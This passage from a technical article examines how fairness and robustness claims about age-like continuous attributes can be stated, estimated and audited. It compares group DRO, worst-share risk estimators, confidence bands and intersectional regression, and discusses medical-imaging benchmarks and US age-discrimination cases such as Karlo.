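3. Train a second regressor g to predict age from the features and the true outcome.
4. Add λ times the difference between the squared errors of h and g to the model's loss, and adjust the features to lower the total.

If the outcome is independent of age given the features, knowing the outcome does not help predict age, so h and g have the same error. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, the outcome is 1 for everyone over 50 and 0 for everyone else, and the features carry no information. The first regressor predicts 50 for everyone, with a mean squared error of 300. The second predicts 35 or 65 depending on the outcome, with an error of 75. The penalty is therefore 225λ, which pushes the model to find features that account for the difference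 in outcomes.

As Lin and colleagues prove, the penalty compares only average ages. If the outcome is common at 20 and 80 but rare at 50, g may predict 50 for everyone, and the penalty is zero even though the outcome depends on age. The penalty also does not discourage the use of age, because if the features include exact age, both regressors predict it perfectly and the penalty is again zero.

One of their experiments uses age as the attribute. They trained models to detect insurance fraud among customers aged 19 to 49 and tested them on customers aged 50 to 64. For group DRO and REx, they grouped customers into five-year age bands.

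| Method | Training accuracy, ages 19 to 49 | Test accuracy, ages 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 71.1% |
| REx | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Two regressions, squared error | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Two regressions, absolute error | 82.4% | 76.5% |

Standard deviations were between one and two points. Group DRO did best on the ages it was trained on and worst on the new ones. Its guarantee covers new mixtures of the training bands, which were all below 50, so it does not extend to older customers. The test scores are averages over all the older customers, so they do not show any method's risk at the worst age.

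### What each criterion controls

These criteria can give opposite results for the same model. In the earlier example, the outcome rate rises with age from 0.1 to 0.6. The table compares three predictors, with squared error as the loss.

| Prediction | Independent of age? | Independent of age given the outcome? | Outcome independent of age given the prediction? | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
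| 0.3 for everyone | Yes | Yes | No | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| The outcome rate at the person's age | No | No | Yes | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| The true outcome | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The constant prediction satisfies both independence and separation, but has the highest risk at every age. ERM finds the second predictor when age is the only input and the class is rich enough. This predictor has the lowest risk that age alone allows, and its maximal correlation with age is 1. The perfect predictor has zero risk at every age, but it predicts positive for 10% of the youngest people and 60% of the oldest, so a penalty on dependence on age would push training away from it.

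A model with a low dependence score may therefore still work badly at some ages, and one with a low worst-group risk may still treat ages differently. Which measure to use depends on what would harm people. If the model allocates something everyone wants, such as a loan, unequal predictions may themselves be harmful. For a medical forecast, equal predictions can be unreasonable because age often predicts health. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* makes this objection to an earlier criterion that asks for similar predicted outcomes in different age groups, and argues for similar accuracy instead.

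### Methods that never use the attribute

Other methods also aim for low worst-group loss but do not use the attribute. In an approach associated with work by Hashimoto and colleagues in 2018, the modeller chooses only the share floor α. The simplest version minimises the individual-loss tail described earlier.

For classification errors, the method may not change anything. Suppose each loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a model's overall error rate e is below α. The worst-off share α then contains all the errors, so its average loss is e/α. At α = 10%, a model with a 4% error rate scores 0.4 and one with 3% scores 0.3, regardless of who the errors affect. This score therefore ranks models in the same order as overall error. Singh and colleagues cite earlier proofs that ERM and the tail objective are equivalent in this way for deterministic classifiers. Training normally uses a smoother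 loss, such as log loss, so the resulting model can still differ from ERM's, but error counts alone give no reason to prefer it.

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as death or reoffending. In the widely used Cox model, a person's loss compares their risk score with the scores of everyone still under observation at the time of the event, which violates the standard DRO assumption that each loss depends on one person only. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* solves this by splitting the sample, which works for many survival models. It also gives an exact version for the Cox model that separates the losses by adding parameters.

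On three standard datasets, these versions often scored better on fairness measures than existing fairness penalties, most of which use the sensitive attributes in training. They were less accurate than the same models trained without a fairness objective. The researchers chose which attributes to use in the fairness measures, so the results apply to the groups those attributes define and do not test the worst subpopulation of size α.

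The paper's reasons for not listing groups in advance include that, for attributes such as age, "choosing the 'best' discretization strategy might not be straightforward", and that the worst-served groups may be intersections of several attributes. Dropping the attribute avoids both problems, but it removes the information needed to distinguish an age with high expected loss from scattered individuals whose losses are high by chance.

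### Missing baselines and the meaning of "outperforms"

Experimental papers do not always explain why they leave group DRO out of a comparison. Xu and colleagues, whose smoothing method for continuous targets appeared earlier, include it for faces, webcams and satellite images but not for their fourth dataset, CodeNet, where a language model predicts a program's running time and the attribute is the programming language. They also omit RnC, a method that learns features ordered by the target, from the CodeNet table. They state which datasets include the two baselines but not why. They note elsewhere that it is unclear how to define groups for group DRO when targets are continuous, but this applies equally to the three datasets that include it.

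CodeNet has 13 languages with 1,500 training programs each, so no group is empty or small, and group DRO by language would have been easy to apply. Xu and colleagues report no result for it. The error on the worst language was 350 milliseconds for ERM, 299 for reweighting by the inverse square root of frequency, and 287 for F-MDS, the better of their two main methods on this measure. Standard deviations were about 10. Group DRO by language would train directly for the lowest worst-language loss, so without its result we can't tell whether F-MDS does better than group DRO on the worst language.

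The omission also affects their overall ranking, which averages each method's rank over about twenty error measures per dataset. L-MDS, their other main method, comes first with an average of 3.55, and group DRO comes fourth with 5.68. But L-MDS's average includes CodeNet, while group DRO's covers only the other three datasets. Including CodeNet tends to lower a method's average because only 9 methods are ranked there, against 12 on the others. On the three shared datasets, L-MDS averages 3.97, still ahead of group DRO but behind F-MDS, which comes first with 3.56. The overall ranking also leaves out the inverse-square-root method, which would come third with an average of 4.63, based on the ranks given for each dataset.

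These ranks combine average and worst-case errors, so a method can rank first without having the lowest worst-group error. On PovertyMap, for example, L-MDS has the best average rank, but group DRO has a slightly lower measured error for the worst country.

Other papers compare methods on the goal the new method was designed for, which favours that method. Xi and Yu report that FairReweighing reduces violations of separation by an average of 71% compared with other treatments. They point out that none of their baselines was designed for separation. One targets individual fairness, one independence and one the correct ordering of pairs. When they predicted crime rates with a community's racial composition as a continuous attribute, their measure of violation fell from 0.205 to 0.011, while the share of variance explained fell from 63% to 53%. The measure relies on linear regressions with normal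 errors, so it can miss curved relationships. Neither this study nor that of Störck and colleagues includes group DRO as a baseline or reports the highest risk over the attribute.

Lin and colleagues compare their method with group DRO throughout, mostly by average accuracy on unseen values of the attribute. For house prices, they trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and tested on later ones. They write that their method beats the best baseline by over 5%, but in their table it scores 79.3% and the best alternative scores 77.5%.

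The paper's test on school yearbook photographs is the only one that uses a worst-group score. The score is accuracy in the worst test period after 1970, for a model trained on earlier photographs. The paper's method reached 71.2%, compared with 63.1% for ERM and 61.0% for group DRO. The paper copied the ERM and group DRO figures from an earlier benchmark. These results are evidence about extrapolation to later years, not about which method has the lowest worst-year risk within the period that the training data cover.

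## What can a fairness or robustness claim about a continuous attribute say?

"The model is robust across age" is too vague to test, because whether a model passes depends on unstated choices, such as the loss. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained ordinary ERM networks on one of two collections of chest X-rays and tested them on the other, as part of *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images. In one such test, the network classified 22% of the abnormal images from patients under 20 as normal, but only 4% of those from patients over 80. It classified 27% of the normal images from the youngest patients as abnormal, and 77% of those from the oldest. Which age group is worst off therefore depends on whether the loss counts missed abnormalities or false alarms.

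A claim can limit either the loss itself or the gap in loss between ages. Zong and colleagues argue that the gap matters when people compete for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds. They argue that the worst group's performance matters more in diagnosis, where a good result for one patient takes nothing from another. The gap can shrink because the model gets worse for the people it served best.

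The claim also needs an age range, since data on people aged 20 to 90 contain no information about children. It has to state which sets of ages count as groups, how large a group must be, and which reference distribution measures its size. The stated confidence level should apply to all the groups at once. If an audit gives each of 20 separate age bands a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 64%.

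### One sentence, several guarantees

Suppose the loss is the error rate and ages range from 20 to 90. Each version below is testable once it includes a confidence level, such as 95% for the whole statement. The percentages are only examples.

| Guarantee | What the claim becomes | Who is left unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | The error rate is at most 10% in the whole population | Any group small enough to have little effect on the average |
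| Fixed bands | The error rate is at most 15% in each of seven ten-year bands | People at a bad age within a band that is good on average |
| Worst-share average | No set of ages holding at least 10% of people has an error rate above 15% | Groups with less than 10% of people, and groups that differ in more than age |
| Age intervals | No unbroken age range holding at least 5% of people has an error rate above 15% | Narrower ranges, and people at bad ages scattered among good ones |
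| Every age | The error rate is at most 20% at each age, if it changes by at most one percentage point per year | People near a jump in the risk curve, where the assumption fails |
| Best model for each group | In each listed group, the error rate is within two points of the best benchmark model's | Groups that every benchmark model serves badly |
| Independence | Predictions have the same distribution at every age | People at ages where the predictions are wrong |

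As a robustness claim, the worst-share version covers limited changes in the mix of ages, but not a new scanner that produces worse images of older patients.

The floors in the table are measured in numbers of people. A floor measured in years of age would in principle also protect the very old, but an audit may include too few of them to check the claim.

### Estimating the worst-share average of a finished model

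Li, Namkoong and Xia, in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate the worst-share average W(α) of a model that is already trained. They need only one loss per person, and the evaluation data must be separate from the training data. For age, the procedure is:

1. Divide the evaluation data into K equal parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other parts, fit a regression that predicts a person's loss from their age. Any machine-learning method will do. Call the fitted risk curve r̂.
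3. On the same parts, find the threshold q̂ that r̂ exceeds for a share α of people.
4. On the part set aside, apply the dual formula for W(α) to r̂, and add the correction (1/α) × average of [ 1{r̂(A) ≥ q̂} × (ℓ − r̂(A)) ].
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the K results.

If exactly a share α of the held-out people are above the threshold, the dual formula gives the average predicted loss of those above it, and the correction replaces this with their average actual loss. The method therefore uses one part of the data to identify the worst-off people and another to measure their loss. If it used the same people for both, those with unlucky outcomes would tend to end up in the worst-off group and push the estimate up.

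After this correction, a fitted curve that is too high or too low everywhere does no harm. The remaining error comes from choosing the wrong people, and it is usually small. In the earlier example, the risk curve peaks at age 70 and falls by 0.01 per year on either side, and W(10%) is 0.582. If the fitted curve puts the peak at 72, the chosen tenth of the population has an average risk of 0.576. The fitted curve is wrong by 0.02 for most ages, but the estimate is wrong by only 0.006. Halving the shift to one year reduces the error to about 0.0014, a quarter as much.

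Apart from sampling noise, this remaining error always makes the model look better than it is, because no other tenth of the population can have a higher average risk than the true worst-off tenth. An auditor who fits a poor risk curve will therefore tend to miss problems.

### What the guarantees require

The main theorem gives an approximate confidence interval whose width shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), as for an ordinary average. The fitted curve may converge more slowly, but its largest error must shrink faster than n^(−1/3). With a single attribute, the rates given earlier are fast enough if the risk curve has two bounded derivatives, but slightly too slow if it is only known to be Lipschitz.

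The theorem also requires the values of r(A) to be spread smoothly around the threshold, so the risk curve cannot be flat there. This excludes a model with exactly the same risk at every age, the ideal case for fairness. It also excludes a model with one error rate below age 80 and another above it. The estimate may still be good in these cases, but the theorem does not justify its interval.

Li and colleagues prove further bounds that hold at any sample size when losses are bounded. One of them has no direct dependence on the number of attributes, which makes it usable in principle when a large neural network predicts the loss. Its error includes a term

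(2/α) × C × (2K log(2/δ) / n)^(1/4),

where each part's bound fails with probability at most 3δ and C is an unspecified constant. With 10,000 people, five parts, α = 10%, 95% confidence and C = 1, this term is about 5. For losses between 0 and 1 that is no guarantee at all, so a practical audit has to rely on the large-sample interval.

### What "certifies" means

An auditor may find it easier to set the highest acceptable loss than to choose α. Li and colleagues therefore define a certificate of robustness, α*, as the smallest share floor at which W(α) is still acceptable, so a lower α* is better. For the risk curve a² and a limit of 0.6, α* is about 47.5%. Every group with at least that share of the population is within the limit, but some smaller groups are not.

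The certificate is a statistical estimate, not a proof about the model. It applies to the chosen attributes, loss and limit, and to the population the data came from. The formula used for α* also omits the correction for errors in the fitted curve, so it does not have the accuracy of the corrected estimate of W(α).

Only one of their experiments, a simulation, uses a single continuous attribute. In it, they reversed the relation between inputs and label for the 5% of people with the highest values of that attribute, and set α to 30%. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000, the estimates approached the true value of 0.647.

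The second experiment concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. Li and colleagues compared four models on data from 4,788 patients and defined subpopulations by all the recorded features, including age, race and genetic markers. They derived a floor of 5% from the share of the least represented racial group aged 50 or over. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models at every floor, so in this sense the method certified it as no less robust than the others. This does not mean that any of the four models was good for small groups, since the loss over the worst-off 5% was up to six times the average.

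The third experiment tested whether the method could help choose between models before deployment. The models classified land use in satellite images, and the evaluation used 11,483 images from 2003 to 2013. Subpopulations depended on location, year and cloud cover, and in some tests also on the true label. One model was built on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The others started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much smaller dataset.

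| Model | Accuracy, 2003–2013 | Average loss, 2003–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariance penalty | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

On the older images, the DenseNet with an invariance penalty had the lowest average loss, but the CLIP-based model had the lowest worst-share average loss and also did best on the newer images. This is encouraging, but it is one success in a comparison of four models. The theory does not explain it either, because no reweighting of images from 2003 to 2013 can produce images from 2016.

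### A confidence band for the whole risk curve

The worst-share average is a single number, so it does not show which ages have high risk. A simultaneous confidence band shows this by giving an upper and a lower limit on the risk at every age, with a 95% probability that the entire risk curve lies between them.

Suppose an audit has 10,000 people with ages spread evenly from 20 to 90, and divides them into 20 groups of 500, each covering three and a half years. If the error rate is near 10%, a 95% interval for one group is about ±0.026. For all 20 intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must be about ±0.041. These intervals bound only the group averages. If the error rate changes by at most 0.01 per year of age, the rate at any single age is within 0.0175 of its group's average, so a band of about ±0.058 around each group's estimate covers the error rate at every age in the group.

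Overlapping windows give a smoother band. The auditor estimates the risk and its standard error at each age, then resamples the data many times. For each resample, the auditor records the largest difference from the original curve at any age, measured in standard errors. To set the width of the band, the auditor multiplies the standard errors by the value that this largest difference exceeds in only 5% of resamples. This multiplier is smaller than it would be for the same number of separate groups, because neighbouring windows share most of their people. Resampling measures only chance error, so the allowance for smoothing still depends on a Lipschitz constant, or a similar assumption, from outside the data.

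The worst-off tenth in the same audit contains about 1,000 people, and the margin for their average error is about ±0.02. The worst-share average is more precise if the claim concerns groups of that size. A band is better when someone needs to know where the problem is, or when the claim has to cover each age.

### Small intersecting groups

Audits often combine age bands with other attributes, which leaves few people in some groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) combined four 20-year age bands with four racial categories and two genders. A sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes included 620 women over 80, but only six of them were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients.

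Their method treats each group's measured performance Z_g as a noisy observation and fits a regression to all 32 at once, by minimising

sum over groups of (prediction for g − Z_g)² / σ_g² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients).

Here σ_g² is the variance of the measurement, which is larger for small groups. The regression has a coefficient for each age band, race and gender, one for each combination of the three, and some for clinical features such as the number of earlier hospital visits. With λ = 0, the regression reproduces the separate measurements. As λ grows, all the predictions move towards a common value. The researchers choose λ by testing predictions on held-out data.

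Pooling helps because the estimate for a group of six also uses data from larger groups. Empirical Bayes, a related method they tested, is the simplest example. Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, true rates differ between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a group of six has three errors. The group's own rate of 50% gets a weight of about 14% and the overall rate gets the rest, so the estimate is about 16%. In a group of 620, the group's own rate would get a weight of 95%.

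Structured regression was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of at most 25. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Empirical Bayes and another classical shrinkage method were about as accurate, but the researchers knew of no standard way to compute confidence intervals for them.

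This approach has two limitations for a worst-group claim. Pulling extreme estimates towards the average reduces total error, but it can hide a small group that really is served badly. The intervals are also valid only for one group at a time, so a statement about the worst of the 32 would need intervals about 1.6 times as wide.

The method also ignores the order of the age bands, so it treats the 60 to 79 band as no closer to the 80 to 99 band than to the 20 to 39 band. Adding a smooth function of age to the regression would make use of that order, but Herlihy and colleagues do not test this.

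They also compared models with and without certain features to test whether performance differs between groups at all. Selection rates, false positive rates and accuracy varied with age, race and gender even after they controlled for clinical features. They detected no variation in false negative rates, but warned that the samples were too small to conclude that the rates were equal.

A second dataset, with 4,282 recordings of only 105 speakers, showed why it matters to count people instead of recordings. Treating every recording as independent gave strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender in speech-recognition errors. With one average per speaker, that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects of race and gender remained.

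### How medical-imaging benchmarks divide age

Zong and colleagues divide age in three ways, depending on the dataset. They split two chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and the skin-image collection HAM10000 into five bands, with cuts at 20, 40, 60 and 80. They split most of the others into two groups at 60. A set of retinal scans called OCT includes only people over 55, so they split it at 75. They report results for only one division of each dataset, so the results do not show whether different cut points would change the ranking of methods.

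They measure the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The table shows the AUC for the worst age group, as a percentage, in six of their datasets.

| Dataset | Age groups | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Five | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Five | 81.1 | 78.6 |
| HAM10000 | Five | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| OCT | Two, split at 75 | 91.4 | 97.6 |
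| ADNI 1.5T (brain scans) | Two, split at 60 | 92.4 | 72.7 |
| PAPILA (retinal photographs) | Two, split at 60 | 53.2 | 58.3 |

Across all datasets and attributes, none of the ten alternatives was significantly better than ERM. A simpler change, choosing among ERM models by their worst group's validation AUC instead of the overall AUC, significantly improved the worst group's result. This choice also depends on the cut points, because they define the bands on which the models are compared.

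Some of these figures rest on very few patients. PAPILA has 420 images, a fifth of them for testing. Based on the shares Zong and colleagues report, the test set should contain about 36 images of people under 60, about three of them showing disease. HAM10000 has about 240 images of patients under 20, only one of them malignant. Computing an AUC requires at least one ill and one healthy case, and most random test sets will not include that one malignant image, so they cannot provide an AUC for this age group. The "worst age group" in that dataset will then usually be the worst of the other four.

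The AUC causes a further problem for age bands. It compares pairs of patients instead of averaging individual losses, so widening a band can make its AUC better than the AUC at any single age inside it. This cannot happen with an average loss. Suppose half the patients in a band are 62 and half are 85, and that 10% of the younger and 50% of the older patients are ill. If a model gives everyone of the same age the same score, and gives the older patients the higher score, its AUC is 0.5 at each age, no better than chance, but 0.74 for the whole band. A good AUC for "60 and over" may therefore show only that the model can recognise age.

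Other researchers have divided the same data differently. *FairTune* (2023), a method for fine-tuning medical-imaging models, follows the MEDFAIR preprocessing but splits age at 60 for CheXpert and HAM10000 as well. By the MEDFAIR counts, people under 20 make up less than 2% of the younger CheXpert group, so even a very poor result for them would barely affect the group's overall result. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) divides CheXpert into three groups, with cuts at 35 and 60, and tests for significant differences between each pair. The three papers also differ in their models and measures, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the cuts.

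*OphMAE* (2026), which studies a model for eye scans, finds that disparities are larger and more variable for age than for the other attributes tested, and that which of two models is fairer depends on the disease and the measure. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), by contrast, reports broadly consistent performance across age, sex and race for brain scans. It measures fairness by the gap between the highest and lowest AUC among groups. Chance widens this gap as groups become smaller and more numerous, so a gap across two age groups is not comparable with a gap across five.

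The choice of bands is also contested outside medicine. Störck and colleagues cite a survey that lists treating age as a category among the sources of age-related bias in AI. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) keeps groups but derives them from the data, and its main example is skin tone in face images. Groups chosen this way can reveal a disparity that standard groups average out. But chance will exaggerate the disparity if it is measured on the same data, so the final measurement needs separate data or a correction for the search.

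### Workers over 40 and workers over 50

The same choice between a fixed group and a search for the worst-off one arises in United States employment law. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 or over, who can bring a "disparate impact" claim against a policy that does not refer to age but harms older workers more. Suppose a company has as many workers in their forties as workers aged 50 or over, and it lays off 15% of those under 40, 5% of those in their forties and 20% of those aged 50 or over. The layoff rate for all workers aged 40 or over is 12.5%, so a comparison with the under-40s shows no harm to older workers, even though those aged 50 or over are four times as likely to lose their jobs as those in their forties.

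In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (Smith, 2017), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed workers over 50 to bring a disparate-impact claim. According to the law firm Ogletree, the company dismissed 100 employees on a single day in March 2009 and let unit directors choose whom to dismiss, without training or guidelines. Another firm, Seyfarth, summarises the court's reasoning as being that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids disparate impact based on age, not merely on being over 40. The court held that the law permits comparing workers over 50 with younger workers, but did not decide whether the company had discriminated.

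According to McGuireWoods' *Old and Older* (2017), the Third Circuit's decision in *Karlo* conflicted with rulings in the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits. An employer's duties could therefore depend on where it operated. The Second Circuit had objected in 1989 that any claimant could use their own age as the lower limit of a group. The Eighth Circuit had warned in 1999 that employers would have to equalise outcomes across a practically infinite number of age groups. NT Lakis, a law firm that represented an employers' association in the case, called the decision contrary to common sense.

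The threshold of 40 also matters in litigation over hiring software. In May 2025, a federal district court in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue an age claim together in *Mobley v. Workday*. They argue that Workday's screening tools disadvantage older applicants, but the court did not decide in that order whether this is true. A test that compares applicants aged 40 and over with younger ones would put a 41-year-old and a 70-year-old in the same group.

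Fixed legal bands let auditors compare employers, or the same employer in different years, because nobody has chosen the groups to suit the result. An employer knows in advance what to check, and broad groups contain enough people for a reliable comparison. Searching for a bad band can also produce false alarms. In *Karlo*, the trial court excluded the workers' statistical evidence partly because their expert had tested several age groups without correcting for the multiple tests. The appeals court sent that decision back for reconsideration.

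A comparison at 40 cannot detect the pattern in the layoff example, however large the workforce, so a fixed band is not enough on its own to find it. A wider search is feasible even with infinitely many possible age limits, because a workforce of n people contains at most n + 1 different groups of the form "everyone over age t". Testing every whole-year limit from 40 to 70 takes 31 comparisons, and a simple correction for all of them makes each interval about 1.6 times as wide as for a single test. A minimum group size would exclude claims that rest on a handful of people. An audit could report both the fixed comparison at 40, which keeps employers comparable, and the corrected search, which can detect harm concentrated among the oldest workers.
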